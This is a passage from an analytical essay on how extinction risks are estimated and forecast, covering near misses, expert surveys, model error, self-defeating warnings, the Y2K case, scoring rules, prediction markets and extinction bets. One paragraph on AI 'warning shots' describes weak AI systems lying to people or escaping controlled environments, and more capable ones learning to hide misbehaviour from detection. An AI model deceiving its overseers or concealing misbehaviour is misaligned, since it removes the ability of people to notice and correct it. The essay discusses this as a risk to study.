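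Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for insurers, recommends using near misses in this way for rare events generally. Beard and colleagues illustrate his point with an asteroid that has a 0.4% chance of striking each year. There is a 67% chance of seeing no strike in a century, and anyone who looked only at strikes would then underestimate the danger. But astronomers could also count the asteroids that passed nearby and use geometry to estimate how often one would hit. A circle with ten times the Earth's radius has 100 times the area, so about one in 100 asteroids that cross it at random will hit the Earth, if we ignore gravity.

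In 2008, the American engineer Martin Hellman estimated how often a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 would lead to a full-scale nuclear war. He multiplied the frequency of events that could start a crisis by the chance that one does, the chance that somebody then uses a nuclear weapon, and the chance that this escalates to full-scale war. His estimate was between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. Beard and colleagues note that he openly chose his evidence so as not to seem alarmist.

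To get from war to extinction we need a fifth number, the chance that a full-scale war kills everyone. Petrov's decision has no bearing on it, and neither does any other close call, because each ended before the war began. Scientists can only model what would follow, and they disagree about how much smoke from burning cities would reach the upper atmosphere. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one model in which a war between the United States and Russia kills more than five billion people, which would still leave about three billion. The yearly risk of extinction depends almost entirely on what we assume about them:

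| Chance that a full-scale war kills everyone | Yearly extinction risk, Hellman's low figure | Yearly extinction risk, Hellman's high figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 200 million |

Hellman's low and high figures differ by a factor of 25, while the assumptions about the last step differ by a factor of 100,000. Even if historians uncovered more close calls and narrowed Hellman's range considerably, the bottom row would still be 100,000 times lower than the top one.

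Close calls with AI raise a further problem. Carlsmith calls it a "warning shot" when a fairly weak system lies to people or breaks out of a controlled environment, and people notice and correct it. He thinks warning shots would be important evidence about the early steps of his scenario. But more capable systems would be better at predicting which misbehaviour people will detect, so warning shots could become rarer even if nobody had fixed the underlying problem. While fewer close passes by asteroids are good news, fewer warning shots could mean either that AI systems are safer or that they are better at hiding misbehaviour.

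### Asking experts

About 45% of the sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI. The most widely quoted estimate is from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the risk of existential catastrophe in the coming century at one in six, including one in ten from AI and one in 30 from engineered pandemics. Ord said he meant the numbers to be right only to an order of magnitude. Experts surveyed at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19%. But two biosecurity researchers called the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely low, which is hard to reconcile with Ord's one in 30.

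Estimates vary most for AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard talk gave a median answer of about 50% to a question from a survey of AI researchers, whose own median was 5%. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend.

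titotal offers several explanations for why estimates differ by orders of magnitude. One is that nothing limits the error. People who don't know the population of Tanzania can still be sure that it is above ten thousand and below a few billion. A probability can be 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 billion, and common sense doesn't rule out either.

The answer also depends heavily on how the question is worded. In one survey, college graduates who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for extinction by 2100. The researchers then gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. People rarely use percentages below 1% in daily life, while "1 in X" brings lotteries to mind, so both formats may have pulled the answers towards familiar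 numbers.

Some people also give a high probability because they want to sound modest. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked whether Yellowstone will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. He thinks 99% confidence in "no" would be arrogant, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower. Ignorance about volcanoes is no reason to think eruptions are common. When an expert makes such a guess, colleagues with no better basis for a number can defer to it, and their agreement can then look independent.

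Averaging many opinions removes errors that point in different directions but keeps errors that people share. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the same question. When the models reasoned for longer, their estimates barely changed but their uncertainty grew. Since developers train these models on human writing, including published guesses about this risk, the 241 answers are much weaker evidence than 241 independent opinions would be.

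Averaging experts' estimates can also give inconsistent results. Suppose three experts put the chance that people build superintelligent AI at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 90%, 10% and 50%, respectively. Both medians are 50%, and multiplying them gives a 25% risk of extinction from superintelligent AI. But multiplying each expert's own two estimates gives risks of 9%, 5% and 45%, with a median of 9%.

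Beard and colleagues recommend more structured ways of asking. In the Delphi technique, experts give estimates with reasons, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and revise their estimates. Careful questioning can help too. When the researcher David Manheim interviewed specialists in infectious disease, several denied that a natural disease could ever kill a billion people. He asked them for a fundamental reason why not, and what such a disease would have to be like. By the end only one still called it impossible, now arguing that public health services would always stop it. Discussion can bring out the reasons behind an estimate, but it doesn't always produce agreement. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, neither the worried nor the sceptical participants moved much towards the other side.

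### When the calculation itself is wrong

For some hazards, scientists have calculated extremely low probabilities. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, once spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that its collider would create a disastrous black hole. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means "the argument is sound", the full probability is

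P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. We think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it does. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷.

The total is about 100 times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a more precise calculation would barely change it.

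A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers never need a retraction. Flaws can arise in the calculation, the model, or the underlying theory. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His figure was too low by a factor of more than 100, partly because nobody yet knew about radioactivity.

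An important safety study of an American collider put the risk below 2 in a billion a year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of containing an error. Ord and colleagues say that Tegmark and Bostrom later found a flaw, because the physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. If Thomas is right that survival does count as evidence, then Tegmark and Bostrom were mistaken instead, so in either case capable researchers made a mistake about the risk of destroying the world.

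Scientists can reduce this problem with independent arguments. A later study of CERN's collider argued that tiny black holes would evaporate, and that any that survived would keep an electric charge. It also argued that if both claims were wrong, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars. There would be reason to worry only if all three arguments failed.

The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. In the example above I used 1 in 10,000. With 1 in 100, the total risk would be about 10,000 times the calculated risk, and with one in a billion it would not change. This number should be whatever we would have believed without the argument, because a flaw in an argument for safety is not evidence of danger. Ord and colleagues' method therefore still depends on the kind of judgement that the calculation was supposed to replace.

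Model error matters less when the estimate is already high, and allowing for it can lower the estimate. Suppose someone starts from Carlsmith's 5% but thinks there is an even chance that his argument is badly flawed, and that the risk would be 0.1% if it is. Their combined estimate is about 2.6%, roughly half the original.

### Whether governments should use such numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should ignore probabilities of extinction from AI. Their argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* runs roughly as follows:

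1. A government may restrict people's freedom only for reasons that it can justify to reasonable people who disagree.
2. To justify a probability, a forecaster needs past cases, a reliable theory, or a record of good judgement.
3. Extinction from AI has no suitable reference class.
4. Nobody has a reliable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop.
5. Nobody can have a record that shows good judgement about this kind of event.
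6. So governments should not base policy on these probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the extinction of other animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as past cases on which to base an estimate, but argue that none helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that every reference class is a matter of choice and that AI differs only in degree from a war or a currency crisis, but they think the difference is extreme.

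Narayanan and Kapoor contrast the theory available for forecasting AI risk with that for asteroids, whose paths follow known laws. Some researchers have estimated when AI will match humans by assuming it needs about as much computation as the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach much less reliable than the physics of an impact, and it doesn't address whether anyone would lose control of the AI.

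The remaining source is judgement. Forecasters who are good at predicting elections have shown no skill at predicting extinction, and greatly overestimating very rare events would barely worsen their scores. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect a bias towards high numbers, since people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. They conclude that governments should choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and should not restrict AI development.

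Critics who call these probabilities unreliable are largely right about the evidence, but their argument is weak when it moves from there to a particular policy. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, but NASA still had to decide. When doing nothing is one of the options, people must either use rough probabilities or choose without any.

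A decision can reveal roughly how likely someone thinks an event is. Suppose a government turns down a measure that costs $1 billion and would halve the risk of extinction this century. If it values each of eight billion lives at $1 million, the measure is worth the money at any risk above 1 in 4 million. By refusing, the government acts as if the risk were lower than that. It may not have a precise probability in mind, and it may simply doubt that the measure would work. But even if it declines to name a number, it still has to judge whether the risk justifies the cost.

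Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, similarly argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's word "negligible" is itself a vague estimate, which readers will interpret differently. Numbers also let people compare how they would react to new evidence. In her example, a sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of a certain huge cyberattack at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the risk to one in 1,000. That last figure is a mistake, because the risk after an event can't exceed the risk before it divided by the event's probability, which here is one in 10,000. The mistake supports her case, since nobody would have noticed it if she had used words such as "unlikely" and "worried" instead of numbers.

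One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that when nobody can estimate the risk, policies should also make sense if it is high, and that it is hard to be confident that restricting AI would make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. Their critics reply that developing a dangerous technology also imposes risks on people who never agreed to it. The two sides can therefore agree that the probability estimates are poor and still disagree about whether the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI or those who develop it.

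### Using a range

A forecaster who can't defend a single number can give a range, called an imprecise probability. In one method that Beard and colleagues describe, the forecaster judges how strongly each piece of evidence supports survival or extinction, and leaves the rest unassigned. Evidence about how well humans adapt might give 30% support to surviving the next 1,000 years and 10% to dying out. The other 60% could belong to either outcome, so the probability of extinction lies between 10% and 70%.

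A range is sometimes enough to make a decision. Suppose the risk of extinction this century is between 0.01% and 10%. The $1 billion measure was worth taking at any risk above 1 in 4 million, so it is justified even at the bottom of the range. A measure that also halves the risk but costs $10 trillion is worth taking only if the risk is above 0.25%. That threshold falls inside the range, so the forecaster needs better evidence or another way to choose.

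Evidence can also shift a range. If something happens that is ten times as likely in a world headed for extinction as in one that isn't, Bayes' theorem moves both ends of that range up to about 0.1% and 53%, though the range is still very wide. A forecaster who starts with everything from 0% to 100% can't learn in this way, because no evidence short of certainty will move either end. So forecasters have to justify the ends of their range too, and people who disagree about the best estimate will probably disagree about the ends.

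The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, reports how likely an outcome is separately from how confident its authors are. Extinction forecasters could do the same. They might give both an asteroid impact and extinction from a new weapon a 1 in 120,000 chance, but the asteroid estimate comes from tracking orbits and may hardly change in ten years, while the weapon estimate could rise a thousandfold after one experiment.

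Forecasters also need to say what they assume people will do. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for the Earth, governments would probably try to deflect it. The chance of extinction might then be low only because of the planned deflection, so the low estimate would not justify cancelling it. Beard and colleagues generally assume that people will go on reducing risks about as much as they do now. This assumption is harder to apply to AI, because companies try to make their products controllable as part of ordinary development, and nobody can say clearly what the risk would be if they didn't.

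## Predictions made so that they will not come true

A forecast of danger can change what people do about it. In the Bible, God sends the prophet Jonah to tell the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in 40 days. They believe him and repent, and God spares the city. Jonah had at first run away from the task. According to Shores (2022), in *Diabolical Diagramming*, the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks Jonah ran away because he foresaw that the warning would work and make him a false prophet.

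Jonah's prophecy was a self-defeating forecast, one that becomes less likely to come true because people hear it. Traffic reports work the same way, as Dupuy notes in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. Drivers who hear that a road is jammed take another route, and if enough do, the jam clears and the report looks wrong.

The German philosopher Hans Jonas defended people who give such warnings about humanity's future. He thought it would be unjust to mock "alarmists" when no disaster followed, because "to have been wrong may have been their merit". But alarmists can also be wrong because there was never any danger, and people looking back see no disaster in either case.

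### Risk with and without action

Dupuy points out that people who warn of a disaster to prevent it are describing what would happen if nobody took precautions, not predicting what will happen. This is a conditional forecast, the probability of an event given some condition. An overall forecast also depends on how likely people are to take precautions.

Suppose the risk of extinction from some new technology is 10% if governments do nothing and 2% if they regulate it, and there is a 70% chance that they will regulate it. The overall risk is

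0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%.

A government deciding whether to regulate needs both the 10% risk without regulation and the 2% risk with it. If it mistook the overall forecast of 4.4% for the risk of doing nothing, it would underestimate that risk by more than half. Forecasters who agree completely about the technology can still publish different overall forecasts because they disagree about how likely regulation is. One who thought there was only a 10% chance of regulation would put the overall risk at 9.2%.

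An overall forecast is even harder to get right if governments respond to it. Suppose the true risk is 10% without regulation and 2% with it, and governments regulate only if the published forecast is 5% or more. Any forecast of 5% or more will then be too high, and any lower forecast will be too low.

With a more gradual response, an accurate number exists. If the chance of regulation rises evenly from zero at a published risk of 0% to certainty at 10%, a published risk r is accurate when

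r = (r / 10%) × 2% + (1 − r / 10%) × 10%, which gives r ≈ 5.6%.

But the forecaster would need to know how governments respond to forecasts, which may be harder to predict than the technology. She can avoid the problem by publishing the two conditional forecasts, 10% and 2%, because neither depends on what governments decide.

She also has to be clear about what "if nobody acts" means. Suppose a threat has an even chance of being real. A real threat carries a 20% risk of extinction without action and 4% with it, and a false one carries no risk, so the averages are again 10% and 2%. Now suppose governments investigate first, and act on 90% of real threats and 50% of false ones. Most of the threats they ignore are false, so extinction follows in only 3.3% of cases where they do nothing, compared with 2.6% where they act. Comparing these figures makes action look almost useless, although it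 reduces the risk from a real threat by a factor of five. Governments deciding whether to act need the 10% figure, which is the risk if they did nothing whatever their investigation found.

### Why survival settles so little

Suppose a sceptic thinks the technology has only a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, whether or not anyone regulates it. If humanity survives, the sceptic may feel vindicated, while the person who gave the warning may say the warning worked. The table compares the probability of survival implied by each of their views and by a much more alarming warning.

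| Risk according to the warning | Did people act? | Chance of survival if the warning was right | Survival favours the sceptic by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% without action, 2% with it | Yes | 98% | 1.02 to 1 |
| 10% without action, 2% with it | No | 90% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 90% without action, 2% with it | Yes | 98% | 1.02 to 1 |
| 90% without action, 2% with it | No | 10% | 10 to 1 |

If people acted, survival is almost equally likely whether the warnings or the sceptic's view is correct, so it is almost no evidence of how dangerous inaction would have been. Survival is strong evidence against a warning only if the predicted risk without action was high and people then failed to act.

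In 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow wrote that nuclear war within ten years was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their weapons (Dupuy, *The War That Must Not Occur*). They built more weapons instead, and there was no nuclear war. Snow was wrong to be certain, and his defenders can't say that governments prevented the war by doing what he asked. But if he had put the chance at 10%, ten years without nuclear war would hardly have counted against his forecast.

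Dupuy considers several explanations for why no nuclear war has happened since 1945, including self-interest, deterrence and luck. He suspects that our luck must eventually run out, partly because it should have done so already. If he means that each year of peace makes war more likely, he is mistaken, because those years are evidence, though weak, that the risk is low.

To judge whether the person who gave a warning or the sceptic was right, we need evidence about what would have happened without the precautions. If engineers deflected an asteroid, astronomers could calculate from its earlier orbit whether it would have hit the Earth. For other dangers, investigators can look for similar places that took no precautions, test the parts that people expected to fail, or check for early signs of trouble.

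### The millennium bug

The "millennium bug", or Y2K problem, is a useful test because investigators could do all three. Many computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Some people expected widespread failures and severe economic damage on 1 January 2000, and a few expected the end of civilisation. Organisations worldwide spent about $300 billion on preparations, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, and very little went wrong.

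The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the American share of worldwide spending on the problem, about $100 billion, had been necessary. The Australian economist Quiggin (2004) argues in *The Y2K scare* that organisations worldwide wasted most of the money. He had expressed the same doubts in print before 2000, so both sides were defending positions they had already taken. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that "everyone claimed victory" when 1 January 2000 passed quietly.

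His best evidence comes from countries that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem, yet neither had serious failures. The senators admitted that the lack of trouble abroad was "somewhat surprising". They suggested that outsiders had known too little about how much these countries relied on computers, and had underestimated how many repairs these countries made in the last two months of 1999. Countries that started late could also copy solutions from those that started early. If Italy copied American solutions, it benefited from American spending, and comparing the two countries understates what that spending achieved.

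Tests of individual chips avoid this problem. Forecasters initially predicted that 2% to 3% of the chips built into other equipment would fail. By late 1999, tests pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Repairs do not explain this difference, so the early predictions were badly wrong.

Quiggin also notes that the consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would happen during 1999, since many organisations began their 2000 financial year then. Nobody reported a critical failure that year, so Quiggin concludes that the best estimate for 2000 was zero. That goes a little too far. If we expect N critical failures in total, and they happen independently, the chance of seeing none in 1999 is e^(−0.35N), which is 3% if N is 10 but 50% if N is 2. A quiet 1999 was therefore strong evidence against a general collapse but weak evidence against one or two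 serious failures. Organisations had also repaired many systems by then, so it was better evidence about the value of further repairs than of earlier ones.

The faults were real. Quiggin quotes an official American report that over 70% of companies in surveys had experienced Y2K glitches before 2000, though the public noticed almost none of them. This supports both the people who warned that the faults existed and Quiggin's view that many organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke. The senators doubted that anyone would know the full extent of the problems, because companies and governments had no incentive to report them.

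The evidence counts strongly against the predictions of collapse, but it doesn't show how much of the spending was necessary. For a danger to all of humanity, there may be no comparison case like Italy, so the evidence would have to come mainly from tests like those on the chips.

### Dupuy's explanation of why people don't act

In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, Dupuy mainly wants to explain why people do so little about catastrophes that experts have warned them about. He argues that the main obstacle is that people know a catastrophe is coming and still don't believe it, rather than uncertainty. His example is the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who wrote that before Germany declared war on France in 1914, war had seemed to him "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible". Once it came, Bergson was struck by how easily it had become real. Dupuy adds that if people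 prevent a catastrophe, it goes on seeming impossible, and their efforts look pointless.

Dupuy blames this partly on how we think about time. We usually picture the future as a tree, with branches for the different things that might happen. A catastrophe lies on only some of the branches, and none of them is real yet. He thinks this makes it easy to assume that we'll end up on a safe branch.

He proposes that we think in "projected time" instead. We treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future, imagine ourselves after it, and look back at the present. Noah does this in Anders's version of the flood story, when he mourns people who are still alive. That evening a carpenter offers to help him build an ark "so that it may become false".

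Dupuy took the idea partly from French economic planning after the Second World War. The planners tried to make a self-fulfilling forecast by agreeing on a picture of the future that was attractive enough for people to want it and believable enough for them to bring it about. Dupuy instead wants a picture of a future so terrible that people will prevent it. In *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’*, Childs (2025) quotes him as saying that we should make such predictions "so that they will not come true".

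### Whether people can prevent a certain catastrophe

The obvious objection is that a catastrophe cannot be both certain and preventable. Shores describes two problems that Dupuy acknowledges. It is inconsistent to treat a future catastrophe as fixed and then avoid it, and people who believe it will happen whatever they do may decide to do nothing.

As Shores reconstructs it, Dupuy answers by fixing a date after the catastrophe instead of the catastrophe itself. We say now, for example, that it will have happened by 2100. If it has not happened by then, the prediction becomes false from that point on, but it was still true when we made it. Shores accepts that this makes the theory consistent, because the prediction's truth depends on when we assess it.

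On the ordinary view, if people are alive in 2100, "humans will be extinct by 2100" was false all along. Dupuy thinks it could have been true when someone said it. His view might mean that Jonah's prophecy was true when he made it, but it isn't much use to a forecaster, because knowing that a prediction of extinction is true today wouldn't tell us whether humans will survive.

Shores also asks what people should do when the date passes safely. If they fix a new date each time, they will build up a record of predictions that didn't come true, and the future will look like a branching tree again. He questions why we shouldn't fix a good outcome instead, since on Dupuy's theory we could then take only the actions that lead to it. The French planners had tried something similar.

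In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, Dupuy answers the objection differently. He says the picture of the future should make people prevent the catastrophe, "barring an accident". If the chance of an accident is ε, prevention succeeds with probability 1 − ε. He argues that prevention works only because ε is greater than zero, since a catastrophe that could never happen would not frighten anyone into preventing it. He compares success and failure to two states that exist together in quantum mechanics, and denies that they are separate branches.

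The sensible part of this argument doesn't need a new theory of time. In the earlier example where governments responded gradually, a published forecast of 0% would have been wrong, because governments would have done nothing and the true risk would have been 10%. But a forecaster who thinks prevention will probably succeed no longer regards the catastrophe as certain, and should report a risk of 2% if ε is 2%.

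In *The War That Must Not Occur*, Dupuy holds that we must regard a catastrophe as bound to happen, although we may be able to postpone it forever. A catastrophe can be certain even if people delay it, but if they postpone it forever it never happens, so it is hard to see how it could have been bound to happen.

### A device for motivation

These objections matter less if Dupuy isn't trying to describe what time is really like. Shores quotes him as wanting a theory of time that is consistent and "not true, but useful". Dupuy compares this to physicists choosing a geometry for its convenience. Projected time is therefore a way to motivate people and provides no evidence about how likely extinction is.

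There are psychological reasons to doubt that treating a catastrophe as fixed motivates people to prevent it. Shores points out that Dupuy's plan requires people, including companies that profit from fossil fuels, to coordinate around the same terrible future. He describes a wealthy man who was already building a bunker and who discussed with four others how to control their guards after society collapsed. Someone who sees how strong the opposition is may give up. Shores thinks such people would be more willing to fight if they believed the outcome was still open, which is the opposite of Dupuy's view. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, whom Shores also cites, suggests that people may need to live through a severe catastrophe before they fear one enough, but nobody could live through human extinction.

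Calling extinction certain also makes a warning less useful as evidence. If an expert calls extinction certain in 90% of the cases where the danger is serious and 10% of the cases where it is slight, her saying so should multiply our odds of serious danger by nine. If she would say it in every case because she thinks it motivates people, we learn nothing from it. Her listeners may stop trusting her once a date she predicted passes safely. A forecaster who says "10% if we do nothing, 2% if we act" gives people a reason to act without claiming more than she believes.

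### Derrida on nuclear war

In a 1984 lecture, the French philosopher Jacques Derrida said that nuclear war "has existence only through what is said of it" (quoted in Lütticken, *Apocalypse (Not) Now*, 2015). Derrida counted the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as the end of a conventional war, so in his view no nuclear war had ever taken place.

Derrida was right that an all-out nuclear war has so far existed only in plans, models, speeches and stories, but the danger exists outside them too. The missiles exist, Petrov's false alarm happened, and researchers can study such things without waiting for a war. Lütticken also criticises Derrida's emphasis on language, and draws attention to the effects of nuclear technology on living things, which public discussion tends to keep abstract.

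What people say can still change the risk. Deterrence works only if each side believes the other's threats. Dupuy describes how a government that expects an attack may strike first, in effect retaliating in advance. A prediction of nuclear war could therefore help cause one, which is awkward for Dupuy's own advice. Citizens who believe nuclear war is inevitable might press for disarmament, but commanders who believe it have a stronger reason to launch first.

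## Why extinction forecasts cannot be graded or bet on in the usual way

For ordinary events, forecasting contests discourage people from exaggerating a danger to make others act. They grade each forecast against what happened, so people who exaggerate tend to get worse scores. Grading extinction forecasts in the same way would give everyone a reason to report a number close to zero, because the forecasts could be scored only if humanity survived.

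### How contests normally grade forecasts

A forecast can be graded only after its question resolves, meaning that the outcome is known. Once many questions have resolved, organisers can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely her probabilities match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about 10% of the events she considers 10% likely will happen. But if it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

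Organisers therefore use a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster expects to do best by stating her real credence. A common one is the Brier score. If she states a probability r, her loss is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't, and a lower loss is better. If her real credence is p, she expects a loss of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

The slope of this expression is 2(r − p), so the expected loss is lowest at r = p. For example, someone whose real credence is 10% expects a loss of 0.09 if she reports 10%, 0.10 if she reports 0%, and 0.13 if she reports 30%.

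If the event is human extinction, nobody will be left to calculate the score when it happens. The first term drops out, and the expected loss becomes

(1 − p)r².

A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting a 0% chance of extinction, whatever they believe the chance to be, whether 1% or 90%.

A different scoring formula wouldn't help. Let S(r) be the score that a contest awards for stating r if humans survive. A forecaster who thinks the probability of extinction is p expects a score of (1 − p) × S(r). The number she states doesn't affect 1 − p, so the same r is best for everyone who thinks survival possible. The organisers could design a rule under which the best answer was 5%, but then everyone would have a reason to say 5%.

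Calibration tests fail for a similar reason. Any record people can read contains no human extinctions, so a forecaster who always said 0% will look perfectly calibrated.

*Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quotes a "pseudo humorous" Metaculus comment that recommends forecasting the lowest possible probability of extinction, because nobody will care about the score if humanity dies out. It warns readers not to rely too heavily on Metaculus for such questions.

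But many people evidently don't follow that advice. In January 2025, the 1,285 forecasts on jzima's extinction question ranged from 0.1% to 8%. Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* had only 44 forecasters, with a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. If each forecast counted equally, the higher half must have averaged at least 37%. The scoring gives these people no reason to be honest, but they may have given their honest opinions anyway, or they may have been trying to draw attention to the danger.

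### Long delays and small probabilities

Extinction forecasts would be hard to grade even if someone could score them after an extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), argues that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to extinction, partly because feedback comes so slowly. Money is also a weak incentive over such long periods. At an interest rate of 3% above inflation, a $100 prize payable in 2100 is worth about $12 today.

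The scores also hardly distinguish between small probabilities. If one forecaster says 1%, another says 0.01%, and the event doesn't happen, their Brier losses differ by about 0.0001. The losses of two weather forecasters who said 60% and 70% before a rainy day would differ by 0.07, which is 700 times as much. Yet the first two forecasters disagree about the risk by a factor of 100, enough to change which precautions are worth paying for.

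With ordinary rare events, a long series of questions could settle their disagreement. Suppose the questions are independent, and the forecasters give 1% and 0.01% every time. If none of the events happens in n questions, the record favours the lower forecast by

(0.9999 / 0.99)^n to 1,

which reaches 20 to 1 after about 300 questions. If 1% is right, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 events happens, and each event favours the higher forecast by 100 to 1. So about 300 questions would usually be enough to tell which forecaster was closer.

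The Brier score needs a longer series of questions. The forecaster who says 1% beats the one with the lower forecast only if more than about one event in 200 happens. If 1% is right, she has a 93% chance of being ahead after 1,000 questions. A logarithmic rule, which sets the loss at −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome, works better here, because one event in 300 questions is enough to put her ahead. Karger and colleagues list choosing a scoring rule that rewards such fine distinctions among the main challenges for tournaments on existential risk. They also suggest that forecasters practise with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds.

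Extinction can't supply a series of outcomes for grading forecasts, because there is only one human species and its extinction, whatever the cause, would end the series. Someone could ask every year whether humans will die out that year, but the answers would only show that humans had survived so far, and a forecaster who said 1% could never receive a winning score.

### Why a market price is not a probability

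In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. If traders think the event is 30% likely, the contract should cost about 30 cents, ignoring interest. If it cost 20 cents, they would buy it and push the price up.

A contract that pays $1 if humans go extinct is worthless to anyone who plans to hold it until it pays, because she would be dead by then. She should not pay even one cent for it, however likely she thinks extinction is. She might still buy it to resell earlier, but she would be betting on what other traders will think, and their opinions need not match the real risk because no one could collect the final payment.

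A contract that pays $1 if humans are alive in 2100 doesn't solve the problem either. A safe government bond that pays $1 on the same day also pays only if somebody is there to receive the money. A higher risk of extinction makes both less valuable by the same proportion, so they should cost the same whether the risk is 1% or 50%.

This is a special case of a result that Andrews and Farboodi (2026) use in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* They assume investors place no value on payments after human extinction. The price ratio of two assets that pay on the same date then depends only on what investors expect if humans survive.

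Manifold, a website where people trade on questions with play money, has several markets on human extinction. One, on whether humans will be extinct by 2030, settles as "no" if at least one biological human is alive on 1 January that year. If everyone had uploaded their minds to computers by then, it would settle as "yes" and the uploaded traders could collect their winnings, which is one of the few ways anyone could win a bet that humans will go extinct.

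Manifold users have also tried cancelling a market before its deadline. The page for *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists two questions on whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2030. In September 2024, the ordinary version stood at 7%, and a version that Manifold would cancel in 2027 stood at 12%. Traders who expect their stakes back in 2027 can bet on extinction without expecting to lose if humans survive. That could explain the higher price, but a five-point gap between two play-money markets is weak evidence. The cancellation also removes the reward for being right, so 12% isn't necessarily closer to what traders believe.

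### Paying the pessimist first

Two people can bet on extinction if the optimist pays in advance. The pessimist can use the money in the meantime, and repays it with something extra if the world hasn't ended by an agreed date.

In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan bet Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects it to destroy humanity, that AI outside human control would not end the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms. He paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date. Caplan would also technically win if a pandemic killed everyone, but because he could never collect, he would have offered the same odds on the end of the world from any cause.

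The bet is still open. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) announces a second one on the same terms with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a similar but larger bet, running to the end of 2027, between Colbourn and a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at one in 10 million a year.

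Suppose first that money in 2030 is worth as much as money in 2017. Yudkowsky gains $100 and expects to repay $200 with probability 1 − p, where p is his credence that AI will end the world in time. He breaks even when

100 = (1 − p) × 200, which gives p = 50%.

If both men consider only the money, Yudkowsky should accept the bet if his credence in extinction is above 50%, and Caplan should offer it if his is below 50%.

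Most people prefer to have money sooner, however, even if they are sure the world will survive. If someone discounts later money by a rate i each year for this reason, the break-even credence over the 13 years is

p = 1 − (1 + i)^13 / 2.

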